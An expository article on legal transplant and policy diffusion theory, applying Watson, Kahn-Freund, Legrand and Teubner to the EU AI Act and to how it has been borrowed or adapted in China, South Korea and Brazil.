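# Legal transplants and the global spread of the EU AI Act

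## The EU AI Act and the dispute over whether law can be transplanted

A legal transplant is a rule or body of law that lawmakers adopt from another legal system. The borrowed law is called the donor law, and the system that adopts it is called the host legal order. The practice is very old. Roman law is the basis of most civil codes in continental Europe, and English colonists took much of their law with them to Massachusetts and New Zealand.

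Recent discussions of legal transplants have often focused on the European Union as the donor. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, became a template for privacy laws in many countries, and when the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, commentators asked whether it would also become a model for other countries. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, notes that people already describe laws or bills in Colorado, Brazil and South Korea as influenced by the Act, but doubts that its influence will reach as far as the GDPR's. "Influence" is a loose word, and comparative lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether rules can move between societies at all and what is left of them when they do.

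### What the AI Act contains

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties according to the risk each use of AI poses. It bans some practices outright, including social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or at school. An amending law of July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudifier" apps to the bans, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a client note by the law firm White & Case.

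Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, credit, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must manage risks, check its training data, keep documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before sale, it must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. Organisations that use the system have lighter duties.

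Separate transparency rules require providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and to mark synthetic media as AI-generated. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products, must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for safety and report incidents. The Act applies extraterritorially, binding companies abroad when people in the EU use their systems' output. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

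| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Watermarking, for generative systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products |

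The last two dates come from the 2026 amendment. The duties for stand-alone systems would otherwise have started in August 2026. The part of the Act that foreign legislators have studied most closely has therefore not yet been enforced.

### Watson's argument

The Scottish legal historian Alan Watson gave the debate its vocabulary in *Legal Transplants* (1974; second edition 1993). He argued against the idea, favoured by nineteenth-century German jurists, that a nation's law expresses the spirit of its people, the *Volksgeist*.

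He argues from history that most legal change comes from borrowing rather than invention. His examples range from ancient Near Eastern laws about oxen that gore people to the biblical capital laws of the Massachusetts Bay colony. He allows exceptions, such as the late Roman Republic, a great period of legal development in which Rome took in a great deal of Greek culture but not Greek law.

Watson also argues that borrowed rules work in societies quite unlike the ones that made them. Scotland adopted Roman rules, and South Africa, whose private law is largely Roman-Dutch, adopted the English trust. His *Comparative Law and Legal Change* (1978) goes further, arguing that rules move with apparent ease, that they last a long time, and that the changes they undergo on the way often matter little.

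If both premises hold, law cannot simply mirror the society it governs. Watson wrote in the book that rules are usually not "peculiarly devised for the particular society in which they now operate" (quoted in Gerkens, 2024, *50 Years of Alan Watson's Legal Transplants*), and this did not greatly concern him. He thought anyone looking for the spirit of a people should look at the details in which its law differs from other systems. In *Comparative Jurisprudence*, Ewald (2013) reconstructs the argument step by step and takes its target to be "mirror theories", which hold that social forces wholly determine law. Watson could reject those theories and still think law and society are connected.

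One of Watson's Roman examples concerns the sale of goods. A buyer and a seller agree on the sale of a horse on Monday, with delivery on Friday, and the horse dies on Wednesday. On the majority view of Roman law, the buyer must still pay, because risk passed at the moment of agreement, although ownership passed only on delivery. In French law, both now pass on agreement. In German law, both pass on delivery. Swiss law kept the Roman split. All three systems descend from the same Roman texts, and it is hard to think of a difference between French and Swiss commercial life that would explain why their rules differ. Watson traces the French rule through the writings of jurists such as Grotius, Pufendorf and Barbeyrac, and contrasts chance with *Volksgeist* as an explanation. Roman law itself was less settled than the textbooks suggest. Gerkens points to a passage in Justinian's *Digest* in which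 an official destroys beds in the street before delivery and the seller bears the loss.

The example supports Watson's view well, but it is an easy case because the rule is technical, the parties can usually write a different one into their contract, and no union or industry has much at stake in it.

### Two objections

Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer and former professor of comparative law at Oxford, was interested in rules that people do fight over. His lecture, published as *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (Kahn-Freund 1974), predates Watson's book but bears directly on the premise that borrowed rules work in very different societies. He argued that legal rules lie at various points between a carburettor, which only needs to be fitted properly to work in another car, and a kidney, which a new body may reject.

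Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that a nation's laws depend on its climate, religion, customs and much else, and would suit another nation only by a great coincidence. Kahn-Freund replied that industrial life had erased most of those differences, at least among developed countries, while political differences had grown. He noted that even divorce law now moved quickly from country to country. He concluded that a lawmaker considering a foreign rule should ask whether it depends on a distribution of power that the home country does not share. That distribution depends on the constitution, which settles whether ministers or judges take a given decision, and on organised interests such as employers, unions and churches.

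Kahn-Freund's main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, much of which followed American labour law. In the United States, a collective agreement was generally a formal written document covering a single plant. British unions and employers bargained continuously and left much to unwritten custom, yet the Act treated their written agreements as contracts unless the agreements stated otherwise. It also let a court decide which union an employer should recognise, a choice he thought belonged to a government answerable to Parliament.

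Kahn-Freund expected rejection, and he was right. Employers and unions began adding a clause that made their agreements legally unenforceable, and Parliament repealed the Act in 1974. However, it kept the protection against unfair dismissal, which derived from German law. This fits Kahn-Freund's view that standards protecting individual workers transfer more easily than rules about collective power. A weakness of his theory is that almost any rule that fails will turn out to have had organised opponents, which makes the theory much easier to apply after the event than before it. Watson answered in 1976 that lawmakers can borrow a rule successfully while knowing little about the politics that produced it.

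Pierre Legrand disputed the other premise, that borrowing happens on a large scale. *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’* (Legrand, 1997) opens with Max Weber's advice that comparison should look for what makes each development individual, not for parallels. For Legrand, a rule consists of both its words and the meaning people in a particular place give them, which they draw from their own history and habits of thought. Legrand accepts that words and ideas migrate, but argues that readers in the host legal order give them a new meaning, so the result is always a different rule and the word "transplant" misleads. On this view, Watson's evidence, which spans centuries, would show only that lawmakers copy texts.

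After a talk in Maastricht in 2000, Watson replied with some heat that he had never claimed a rule stays the same when it moves. He suspected that he and his critic were using the same word for different things. He compared a legal transplant to a tomato seedling that a grower raises in a tray and a customer plants in a garden with different soil, fertiliser and light. The plant may flourish or wither, but Watson thought it absurd to deny that it had been transplanted. He added that a shared text can itself draw two legal systems together, because lawyers in both reason from the same words.

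The reply keeps the word "transplant" but weakens the theory. If the receiving society matters that much, counting borrowed rules cannot show how far law is independent of society, as Watson wanted to conclude. The two men are then disagreeing about degree, and evidence can bear on that. Kahn-Freund mentions that Britain took the wording of its race relations law from the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and he thought "national origin" might mean something very different in a country without America's long history of immigration. Yet in the early 1970s the House of Lords and the US Supreme Court each held that the phrase did not cover a person's present nationality. Legrand could answer that the two courts still understood discrimination differently. That may be true, but his thesis cannot be tested if no agreement in results can count against it.

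### A borrowing inside the EU

The drafters of the AI Act also borrowed, but from a neighbouring field, EU product-safety law, rather than from a foreign country. Graser (2021), in *Rechtstransfer*, suggests that the idea of legal transfer can also cover movement between fields within one legal order, such as the spread of proportionality from public law into private law in Germany. The AI Act is a transplant only in this wider sense.

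The AI Act regulates high-risk systems in much the same way that the EU has regulated products such as lifts and toys for decades. Legislators write general safety requirements, and private standards bodies turn them into detailed technical standards. If a manufacturer follows the standards, its product is legally presumed to comply. The manufacturer then completes a conformity assessment, sometimes with an outside testing body, and puts on the CE marking, which lets the product circulate throughout the EU. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Under the Act, the procedure has to protect fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, in addition to health and safety.

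The EU protects fundamental rights from AI through product-safety law, the kind of law that covers lifts, partly because of its treaties. Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the EU has only the powers its member states confer on it, and that it justifies its product-safety regime, including the AI Act, as regulation of the internal market. Its powers over fundamental rights as such are more limited.

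Watson would not be surprised that the drafters chose a legal form they knew and had the authority to use, even though it was designed for machines. He would expect it to fit AI less well and later lawyers to correct the problems. The Act already contains one correction: public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, a duty that has no counterpart in the law on lifts.

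Kahn-Freund would want to know who sits on the standards committees. Engineers from lift companies know how lifts fail, and their employers have good reason to prevent it. But employers, unions and equality bodies disagree about whether a hiring tool may reject women somewhat more often than men, and the borrowed procedure leaves part of the answer to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations. Kahn-Freund would expect a loss of political responsibility, which was also his complaint about the British labour court. Kaminski and Selbst have a similar worry. They call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a soft body of technical standards, and think this design threatens both the Act's substance and its legitimacy.

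For Legrand, fundamental rights would lose their meaning in a conformity assessment. A lift conforms if it carries its rated load, whereas a court finds a violation of rights after hearing a particular person and weighing the reasons for the interference. In a conformity assessment, "fundamental rights" comes to mean a hazard that a company can measure and reduce before sale. Kaminski and Selbst give this reading some support, since they find no individual right of redress in the Act, and its institutions monitor products on a market instead of hearing cases about rights. People can complain to the market authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions, but neither step brings them compensation. Still, the Act adds this thinner notion of rights without replacing the older one, so a rejected applicant keeps whatever claims she has under discrimination law and the GDPR.

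The procedure has not yet been used for hiring tools, so all of this is prediction. White & Case notes that many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were still in development when the EU postponed the high-risk duties. They may have been unfinished because product standards are a poor fit for rights, or equally because committees had to write standards for a technology that changes every few months.

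### Borrowing, parallel invention or a common source

Watson, Kahn-Freund and Legrand mostly discuss cases in which everyone agrees that one lawmaker copied from another. With AI laws, the copying often has to be proved. Two legislatures that face the same technology may adopt the same rule separately. A legislature does not need a foreign model, for example, to think of requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Both legislatures may also have copied from a third text.

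Dates can rule out borrowing, because drafters cannot copy a text that does not yet exist, even in draft. Shared wording is better evidence if it is distinctive. Anyone might choose the phrase "high risk", but a long clause in the same unusual order is unlikely to be an accident. Explanatory notes, committee papers and drafters' recollections sometimes settle the matter, but drafters do not always know their own sources. Gerkens found that the definition of an obligation in Belgium's new civil code is almost a literal translation of a passage in Justinian's *Institutes*, and asked the man who wrote it. The drafter was unaware of the source and considered it simply the traditional definition. He had, however, studied Roman law at Liège, where the lecturer always taught the subject from that passage.

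The AI Act's definition of an AI system passes all these tests. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a definition in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had defined AI as software developed with listed techniques. The final Act, on which negotiators reached political agreement in December 2023, instead describes a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The quoted words appear in the OECD's revised text but not in any of the three EU institutions' earlier official positions. The Act's recitals, the paragraphs that set out its purposes, call for close alignment with the work of international organisations. Almada also treats the definition as the OECD's.

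The OECD may also have borrowed some wording from the EU. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 already contained the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives", which the OECD officially adopted five months later. The drafters knew of each other's work, and the two texts probably developed together.

The definition also serves a different purpose in the Act. In the OECD's non-binding recommendation, it helps governments talk about the same thing. In the Act, it determines who has legal duties and who risks a fine, and in February 2025 the Commission issued guidelines explaining it phrase by phrase. Legrand would say that the EU created a new rule, even though it borrowed the wording.

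The Act's influence abroad is hard to trace because a foreign law with the same definition may have taken it from the OECD instead of the EU. Small differences in wording can help identify the source. The Act includes autonomy and adaptiveness in the main sentence of its definition, while the OECD covers them in a second sentence. If a law copies only the OECD's first sentence, as Colorado's since-repealed act nearly did, there is little reason to think its drafters took the definition from the EU.

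## Legal irritants: how borrowed rules change after adoption

A borrowed rule may work differently in the country that adopts it. Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist then at the London School of Economics, thought that the word "transplant" hid this. A patient's body may accept or reject a new kidney, but it remains the same kidney. In *Legal Irritants*, Teubner (1998) proposed the term "legal irritant" for a borrowed rule that unsettles the host legal order and itself changes in the process, so that an attempt to make two countries' laws alike creates new differences between them.

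### Good faith in British law

Teubner's example is a 1993 EU directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, which Britain implemented by regulations the following year. The directive treats a term as unfair if it is "contrary to the requirement of good faith" and heavily disadvantages the consumer. Good faith was an old idea in continental law, but English contract law had no general duty of this kind. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

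German courts and professors have built an elaborate doctrine on the good faith clause of the 1900 civil code. Judges use the clause to add duties to a contract, such as a duty to inform or cooperate, and to stop a party from abusing a right. They even use it to rewrite a contract when circumstances change fundamentally.

Teubner starts from Kahn-Freund's distinction between rules that move easily and rules that do not. He argues that modern law no longer has ties to a society as a whole, only to particular parts of it. Many of these ties are loose, because the law comes into contact with an activity only when a dispute reaches a court. Others are tight, because the rule and the practice developed together. Kahn-Freund had looked for tight ties mainly in politics. Teubner thought this emphasis reflected the Cold War, and that a rule's ties to the economy, technology or health care could matter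 just as much.

He thought good faith was closely tied to the economy. Drawing on political economists such as David Soskice, he described German companies as having patient lenders, fairly autonomous employees, lasting relations with suppliers and strong trade associations. These arrangements depend on trust, and the German duties of loyalty and cooperation reduce the risk that people will abuse it. British companies had short-term finance, weak unions, powerful managers and suppliers who competed hard with one another. A duty to renegotiate a supply contract would have few lasting, cooperative relationships to build on in Britain.

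When a legislature borrows a rule of this kind, lawyers and businesses respond differently. Lawyers fit the rule into their existing concepts and methods. Teubner expected British judges to reason from the facts of common relationships, such as landlord and tenant, rather than build a German-style system. Businesses treat the rule as a cost or a risk and adjust their conduct. This leads to new disputes, and judges adapt the rule to them. Teubner calls this process co-evolution, and it continues until both sides settle down.

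In *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds* (1983), the House of Lords considered a standard contract term limiting a seed merchant's liability. As Teubner reads the judgment, the court counted the seed trade's general use of similar terms against the clause. Under German good faith rules, it makes no difference whether one company or a trade association wrote the terms. Courts in the two countries could therefore apply the same phrase from the directive and reach opposite results on similar facts. Teubner predicted that good faith in Britain would turn from a rule that helps companies cooperate into a limit on what powerful companies may do.

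Later English cases partly support Teubner. English law still has no general duty of good faith, but in *Yam Seng* (2013) the High Court implied one into a long-term distribution contract. The judge mentioned the EU consumer rules as one way the idea had already entered English law. In 2019, the High Court found a similar duty in the contracts between the Post Office and the people who ran its branches. The courts have recognised the duty in particular types of relationship, as Teubner expected, and the Post Office case did restrain a powerful organisation. *Yam Seng*, however, concerns honesty and cooperation between two businesses, which is closer to the German use of good faith than he thought British conditions would allow.

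Legrand claims that only words move between legal systems, and Teubner also expects a borrowed rule to acquire a new meaning. But Teubner objects that Legrand cannot explain the many rules that have moved quickly and smoothly between Western countries, and that appeals to a whole culture are hard to turn into detailed research. Teubner argues that a researcher can identify the particular ties that make a rule hard to move. He also expects the host legal order to change. Good faith, for example, might push English judges towards reasoning from broad principles, though not in the German way.

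### Can the theory fail, and does it need people?

This theory seems hard to refute at first, because a supporter could fit almost any history into one of the three outcomes Teubner allows. The host legal order may reject a rule outright, the rule may destroy the tie between the law and the activity it governs, or the law and the activity may disturb each other until the rule has become something else.

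The theory can be tested only if the person applying it says in advance which rules are tightly tied, and to what. It would then be wrong if a tightly tied rule was absorbed quickly, with courts applying it much as courts in the donor country do and business carrying on as before. It would also count against the theory if loosely tied technical rules changed just as much as the others, although Teubner expects even those to change somewhat as lawyers absorb them. He met this standard reasonably well for good faith, since he named the tie and made a forecast. Anyone who applies his term to an AI law needs to do the same.

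Another objection is that rules do not disturb anything by themselves. In *Driving Irritation*, Schuldt (2023) argues this from the history of corporate crime in Thailand, formerly Siam. Royal charters introduced English-style penalties for companies in the late nineteenth century. Siam then turned to continental codes, and its Penal Code of 1908 covered only human beings. In 1930, its Supreme Court nevertheless held a company liable for a crime that required fault, thirteen years after an English court had taken a similar step. Legislators excluded corporate crimes from the new Criminal Code of 1956. In 1963, the court got around this by attributing the guilty intent of a company's representatives to the company itself, an approach English judges had adopted in 1944.

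The Thai court then applied the doctrine to theft, fraud, defamation and manslaughter, far more widely than English courts did. Thai scholars protested that the court was punishing companies without a written law. Schuldt therefore argues that the conflict resulted from the court's own choice, and that it had less disruptive options. He attributes this choice largely to the prestige of English law after decades of English influence on Thai legal education, but concedes that the court's motives are uncertain because its judgments are very short.

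The judges' training was part of the legal culture that shaped the borrowed rule, as Teubner could reply, but the legislators and scholars worked in the same culture and wanted the opposite result. Schuldt seems right to add that an account of how a rule changed should identify who changed it and what power they had to do so.

### China's data protection law

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, shows how much a legislature can take from a donor law without changing its own political system. According to the official explanation of the 2020 draft, the drafters drew on foreign experience, including that of the EU, the OECD and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. So the GDPR is not the only possible source, but the PIPL resembles it too closely on several points for this to be a coincidence.

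| | GDPR | PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| Legal grounds for processing | Consent, contract, legal duty, vital interests, public task, legitimate interests | Consent, contract or staff management, legal duty, emergencies, news reporting, information already public, other grounds set by law |
| Individual rights | Access, correction, deletion, data portability, safeguards against automated decisions | Largely the same |
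| Reach abroad | Companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there | Companies that offer products or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour, and other cases set by law |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| Enforcement | Independent data protection authorities | The Cyberspace Administration of China, with other government departments |
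| Breaches by public bodies | The authority can order changes; each member state decides whether it can also fine | A superior body or the regulator orders correction |
| Data exports | Permitted where adequate protection follows the data, for example under a standard contract | A state security assessment, certification or a standard contract, depending on the data |

The PIPL has no equivalent of "legitimate interests", the ground European companies rely on to process data without consent for purposes such as preventing fraud. Companies in China therefore depend more on consent. The duties a business owes to an individual are otherwise similar under the PIPL and the GDPR.

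The PIPL differs from European law in how it treats the relationship between the individual and the state. The Cyberspace Administration shares its staff with a Communist Party commission and also controls online content. The PIPL does bind state bodies, but they need not notify people when doing so would impede their official duties. European law also has security exceptions, and a separate directive covers the police. The PIPL also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, and it allows the government to retaliate against countries that discriminate against China over personal data.

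These differences fit Kahn-Freund's emphasis on the distribution of power at least as well as Teubner's emphasis on the economy. They were also in the text from the start. Drafters who take only the parts of a foreign law they want are selecting, whereas irritation in Teubner's sense requires further change after adoption.

The PIPL's data export rules come closer to that. In 2022, the Cyberspace Administration set low thresholds for its security assessments, and foreign companies complained that even routine transfers of staff and customer data had become difficult. In response, it exempted many of these transfers and raised the thresholds in March 2024. But China had already required some companies to store data at home under its Cybersecurity Law of 2017, so the most troublesome part of the PIPL was largely domestic in origin. Home-grown rules can set off the same process, so trouble after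 adoption is not evidence that a rule came from abroad.

### China's rules on algorithms and generative AI

One regulator wrote most of China's AI rules, and their central duties have little to do with the EU. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists four sets of these rules, covering recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), "deep synthesis" or synthetic media (January 2023), generative AI services (August 2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (September 2025).

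China's generative AI rules require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The rules on recommendation algorithms require a similar filing. These requirements extend China's control of online content and have no counterpart in the AI Act.

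Some of the lesser duties do look European. China's recommendation rules let users switch off personalised suggestions, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission published its proposal for the act in December 2020, and the Chinese rule took effect before the EU adopted the act in October 2022. Either side could therefore have borrowed from the other, or neither did, as both governments were responding to the same complaint about the same kind of product. It is similarly unclear whether the labelling duties were borrowed.

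China still had no general AI law in early December 2026. Scholars published a draft in 2024, but Park thought it was unlikely to be adopted. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added only a brief article on AI. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026) that the state's economic planning agency intended to speed up AI legislation, which could mean a single statute or more rules like the existing ones.

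### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is a better test of Teubner's theory because its government substantially changed a borrowed model after parliament adopted it. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act, also called the AI Framework Act, in December 2024, and it has applied since 22 January 2026. Park, a law professor in Seoul, says the country modelled the law on the EU AI Act but made it weaker. He is a critic with a stake in the matter, having advised the science ministry against the EU model in 2021 and later taken part in the work of the presidential council on AI. By his account, the ministry wanted a law quickly and authority over a new field, while civil society groups pressed for EU-style safeguards.

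The act also borrows from other jurisdictions. Legislators replaced the term "high-risk" with "high-impact" late in the process, and Park traces the new term to Canada's failed AI bill. He also finds some Californian influence in the safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* examines the statute alongside its European model. Both laws combine a list of sensitive uses with a test of possible harm to safety or fundamental rights. Both cover hiring, credit, medical devices, public services and transport, though the EU also lists migration and the administration of justice. The Korean act bans no uses of AI. It requires operators of high-impact systems to manage risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep documents.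 These duties resemble the AI Act's high-risk duties but are much less detailed, and the Korean act does not require a conformity assessment before sale. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and applies only to certain violations.

Parliament itself chose that leniency. The ministry made its changes later, through an enforcement decree and guidelines issued in January 2026. The decree exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with their own sectors' laws. The guidelines confine several other categories, including hiring, to fully automated uses. According to Park, the ministry said that few current systems qualified, apart from highly automated cars.

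The ministry also changed whom the Korean act protects. Suppose a developer sells a fully automated hiring tool to a company, and the tool rejects an applicant. Under the EU AI Act, the developer is a provider and the company a deployer, and both have duties that protect the applicant. The Korean act refers mostly to protecting "users", defined as those who receive AI products or services, and the ministry's guidelines treat the hiring company as a user. The developer must therefore protect the company, while the applicant, whom the decision harms, has little protection. The Korean act's provision on impact assessments does cover everyone's fundamental rights, but operators need only "endeavor" to carry them out. The guidelines recommend some attention to affected people, and Park argues that a court could still reject the ministry's reading.

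Park attributes this partly to the ministry's history. The division responsible for AI descends from a telecommunications regulator, and telecommunications law protects a carrier's customers, including business customers. Much as Teubner describes, officials read a European rule through a body of law they already knew, and the rule acquired a different purpose. The ministry also openly wanted to spare ordinary businesses the cost of compliance. This simpler explanation accounts for its decision to relieve hiring companies of duties, but not for parliament's earlier choice of the word "users". Schuldt's point also holds here, since an identifiable ministry reshaped the rule using powers the statute gave it.

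The effects on business are harder to judge. The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Companies have still complained of uncertainty. In November 2026, a lawyer quoted in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) said it was unclear who had which duties and that people harmed by AI lacked adequate means of redress.

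Pressure for change began well before that. In its February 2026 action plan, the presidential council told the ministry to replace "user" with "affected person" and to divide the duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. Between 22 June and 3 August, members of parliament introduced nine amendment bills. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes most of them. One bill would let the state designate and control AI models that threaten national security. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Others would open non-personal data to AI training, exempt minor image editing from labelling, and require security reviews when public bodies use AI.

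Two of the bills would bring South Korea closer to the EU. One would add to the high-impact list AI that assigns work or manages staff, which the AI Act already treats as high-risk. The other would make developers mark AI output in a machine-readable way and leave visible labels to the companies that build services on their models, which resembles the AI Act's division between providers and deployers. None of the bills that 안 describes would replace "user" with "affected person". 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the presidential council decided on 6 November that the government should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with a separate law for defence and security.

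If parliament adopts the council's changes, South Korean law will have moved away from the EU model and then part of the way back. The return is consistent with Teubner's theory, since he expects repeated adjustment before a rule settles. But he also expects the result usually to be new divergence, and a lasting return to the European division of duties would be evidence against that.

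## Policy transfer and diffusion: why governments copy, alter or drop a model

South Korea's parliament and science ministry chose how much of the EU model to keep. Lawyers' theories of borrowing explain more about what happens to a rule after such a choice than about why a government looked abroad in the first place. Political scientists study that question through research on policy transfer, which follows single cases closely, and research on policy diffusion, which looks for patterns across many governments.

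### Policy transfer

Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, define policy transfer as the use of knowledge about policies, institutions or ideas from one political setting to develop policies, institutions or ideas in another. They ask who borrows, what they take, where they take it from, how completely they copy it and how freely they act. Borrowers may be ministers, officials, pressure groups or consultants. A government may copy a law outright, adapt its main ideas, combine several models or just find inspiration in one. Transfer ranges from a voluntary search for lessons, through treaty obligations, to outright imposition.

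Dolowitz and Marsh also give three reasons why a borrowed policy may fail. In an uninformed transfer, the borrower knows too little about how the policy works in its original country. In an incomplete transfer, it leaves out something that made the policy succeed there. In an inappropriate transfer, it ignores differences between the two countries' economies, politics or values. One of their examples is Britain's Child Support Agency, which opened in 1993 and drew on American schemes such as Wisconsin's. Britain largely removed the courts from the process, and the Treasury hoped to save money on benefits, so many separated parents saw the agency as a way to tax them.

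Oliver James and Martin Lodge objected in 2003 that officials always use knowledge from somewhere, which makes policy transfer hard to distinguish from ordinary policymaking. They also doubted that the three kinds of failure explain much. Almost any borrowed policy leaves something out, and observers usually learn only after the policy has failed that the missing part was crucial.

### Diffusion and its four mechanisms

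Diffusion research starts from interdependence, meaning that one government's choice changes how likely others are to make the same choice. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett proposed four mechanisms for this in their *Introduction* to a set of articles on the spread of liberal economic policies.

| Mechanism | Why a government follows | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger government or an international body attaches penalties or rewards | Threats, lawsuits or conditions on money before the change |
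| Competition | It fears losing investment or exports | Changes that follow those of economic rivals |
| Learning | Results elsewhere change its view of what works | Adoption of policies that succeeded, avoidance of those that failed |
| Emulation | Respected peers have made the policy seem the proper thing to do | Adoption regardless of results, with appeals to status or international norms |

The main objection to inferring diffusion from similar laws is that similar problems can produce them without one government influencing another. Anthropologists know a version of this as Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who asked in the 1880s whether customs shared by several societies had arisen separately or come from one source. Gilardi (2016) applies the point to political science, arguing that diffusion is a process, so growing similarity between states' policies does not establish that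 it took place.

Researchers use statistics, among other methods, to test whether governments copy one another or respond separately to a shared problem. They compare many governments over many years, allow for each one's wealth, politics and domestic problems, and check whether adoption still follows the choices of particular other governments. In a 2006 study of children's health insurance in the American states, Craig Volden found that states tended to copy the programmes of states that had cut the number of uninsured poor children. This pattern would be expected if states learn from one another, and a shared problem alone would not explain it.

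The mechanisms of policy diffusion are hard to separate. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) found that scholars had used the same indicators, such as geographical closeness, to measure different mechanisms. Aydin makes a similar point about single cases in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad*, where imposition, automatic imitation and real learning can all produce the same foreign-looking law.

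Too few countries have passed general AI laws for statistics to help much, so the evidence has to come from drafts, official statements and dates. Three of the laws and bills that people most often connect with the EU model, in Brazil, Canada and Colorado, never took effect. Dolowitz and Marsh's reasons for failure concern policies in operation, so they cannot explain why a bill stalls or a legislature changes its mind.

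### Brazil

Brazil's Senate appointed a commission of legal experts in February 2022 to draft an AI law. The experts finished in December 2022, before the final EU AI Act existed, so their European model was the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the experts' text the next year as Bill 2338/2023.

Mendes and Kira (2023), in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, accept that Brazil's AI bill mirrors the AI Act in many respects. Both grade duties by risk, list similar high-risk uses, ban practices such as social scoring and take their definition of AI from the OECD. But Mendes and Kira reject the label "legal transplant" because the bill gives individuals rights they can enforce in court or before a regulator. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone facing a significant decision can contest it and ask for a human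 to intervene. Mendes and Kira connect these rights to Brazilian conditions, noting that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in 2019 were Black. Mendes helped lead the commission that drafted the bill, so she knows its sources better than most but also has a reason to stress its originality.

Part of the addition also has a European precedent. The GDPR already lets people contest certain automated decisions and obtain human intervention. Brazil's 2018 data protection law, which follows the GDPR closely, originally provided for human review, but the government removed that provision before the law took effect. The AI bill would restore it. The drafters seem to have combined two European models with Brazilian concerns, a common form of transfer in Dolowitz and Marsh's scheme.

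The Senate then weakened the text. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) traces the changes. Zanatta and Rielli's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, contributed to the original draft and supports the bill. Senators replaced the proposed central regulator with a network of existing ones, coordinated by the data protection authority. In November 2024, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, the senator in charge of the bill, Eduardo Gomes, removed limits on mass layoffs and workers' right to take part in impact assessments. In December, he dropped a duty on developers of generative AI to identify and reduce risks before selling their systems. Brasil de Fato reported that Google and Meta also opposed the bill. This is consistent with Kahn-Freund's view that organised interests affect legal transplants, although unions and artists were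 organised too, and the artists succeeded.

They won the section on copyright, which would require developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used, respect some objections from rights holders and pay for the use. The AI Act already requires a summary of training data, and EU copyright law lets rights holders opt their works out of commercial data mining. The AI Act has no equivalent to the general duty to pay, which The Rio Times describes as the most contentious part of the debate.

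The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which received it in March 2025. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, planned a vote for 27 May 2026, according to *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a note by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that in June he put off the vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate. In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections. By then, other regulators had begun to act. The Federal Council of Medicine, for example, adopted rules that forbid AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly.

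Brazil's AI bill had 37 other proposals attached to it on 1 October, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still before the Chamber of Deputies on 5 November, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). The bill can outlast the current legislature because the Chamber's rules allow bills from the Senate to carry over.

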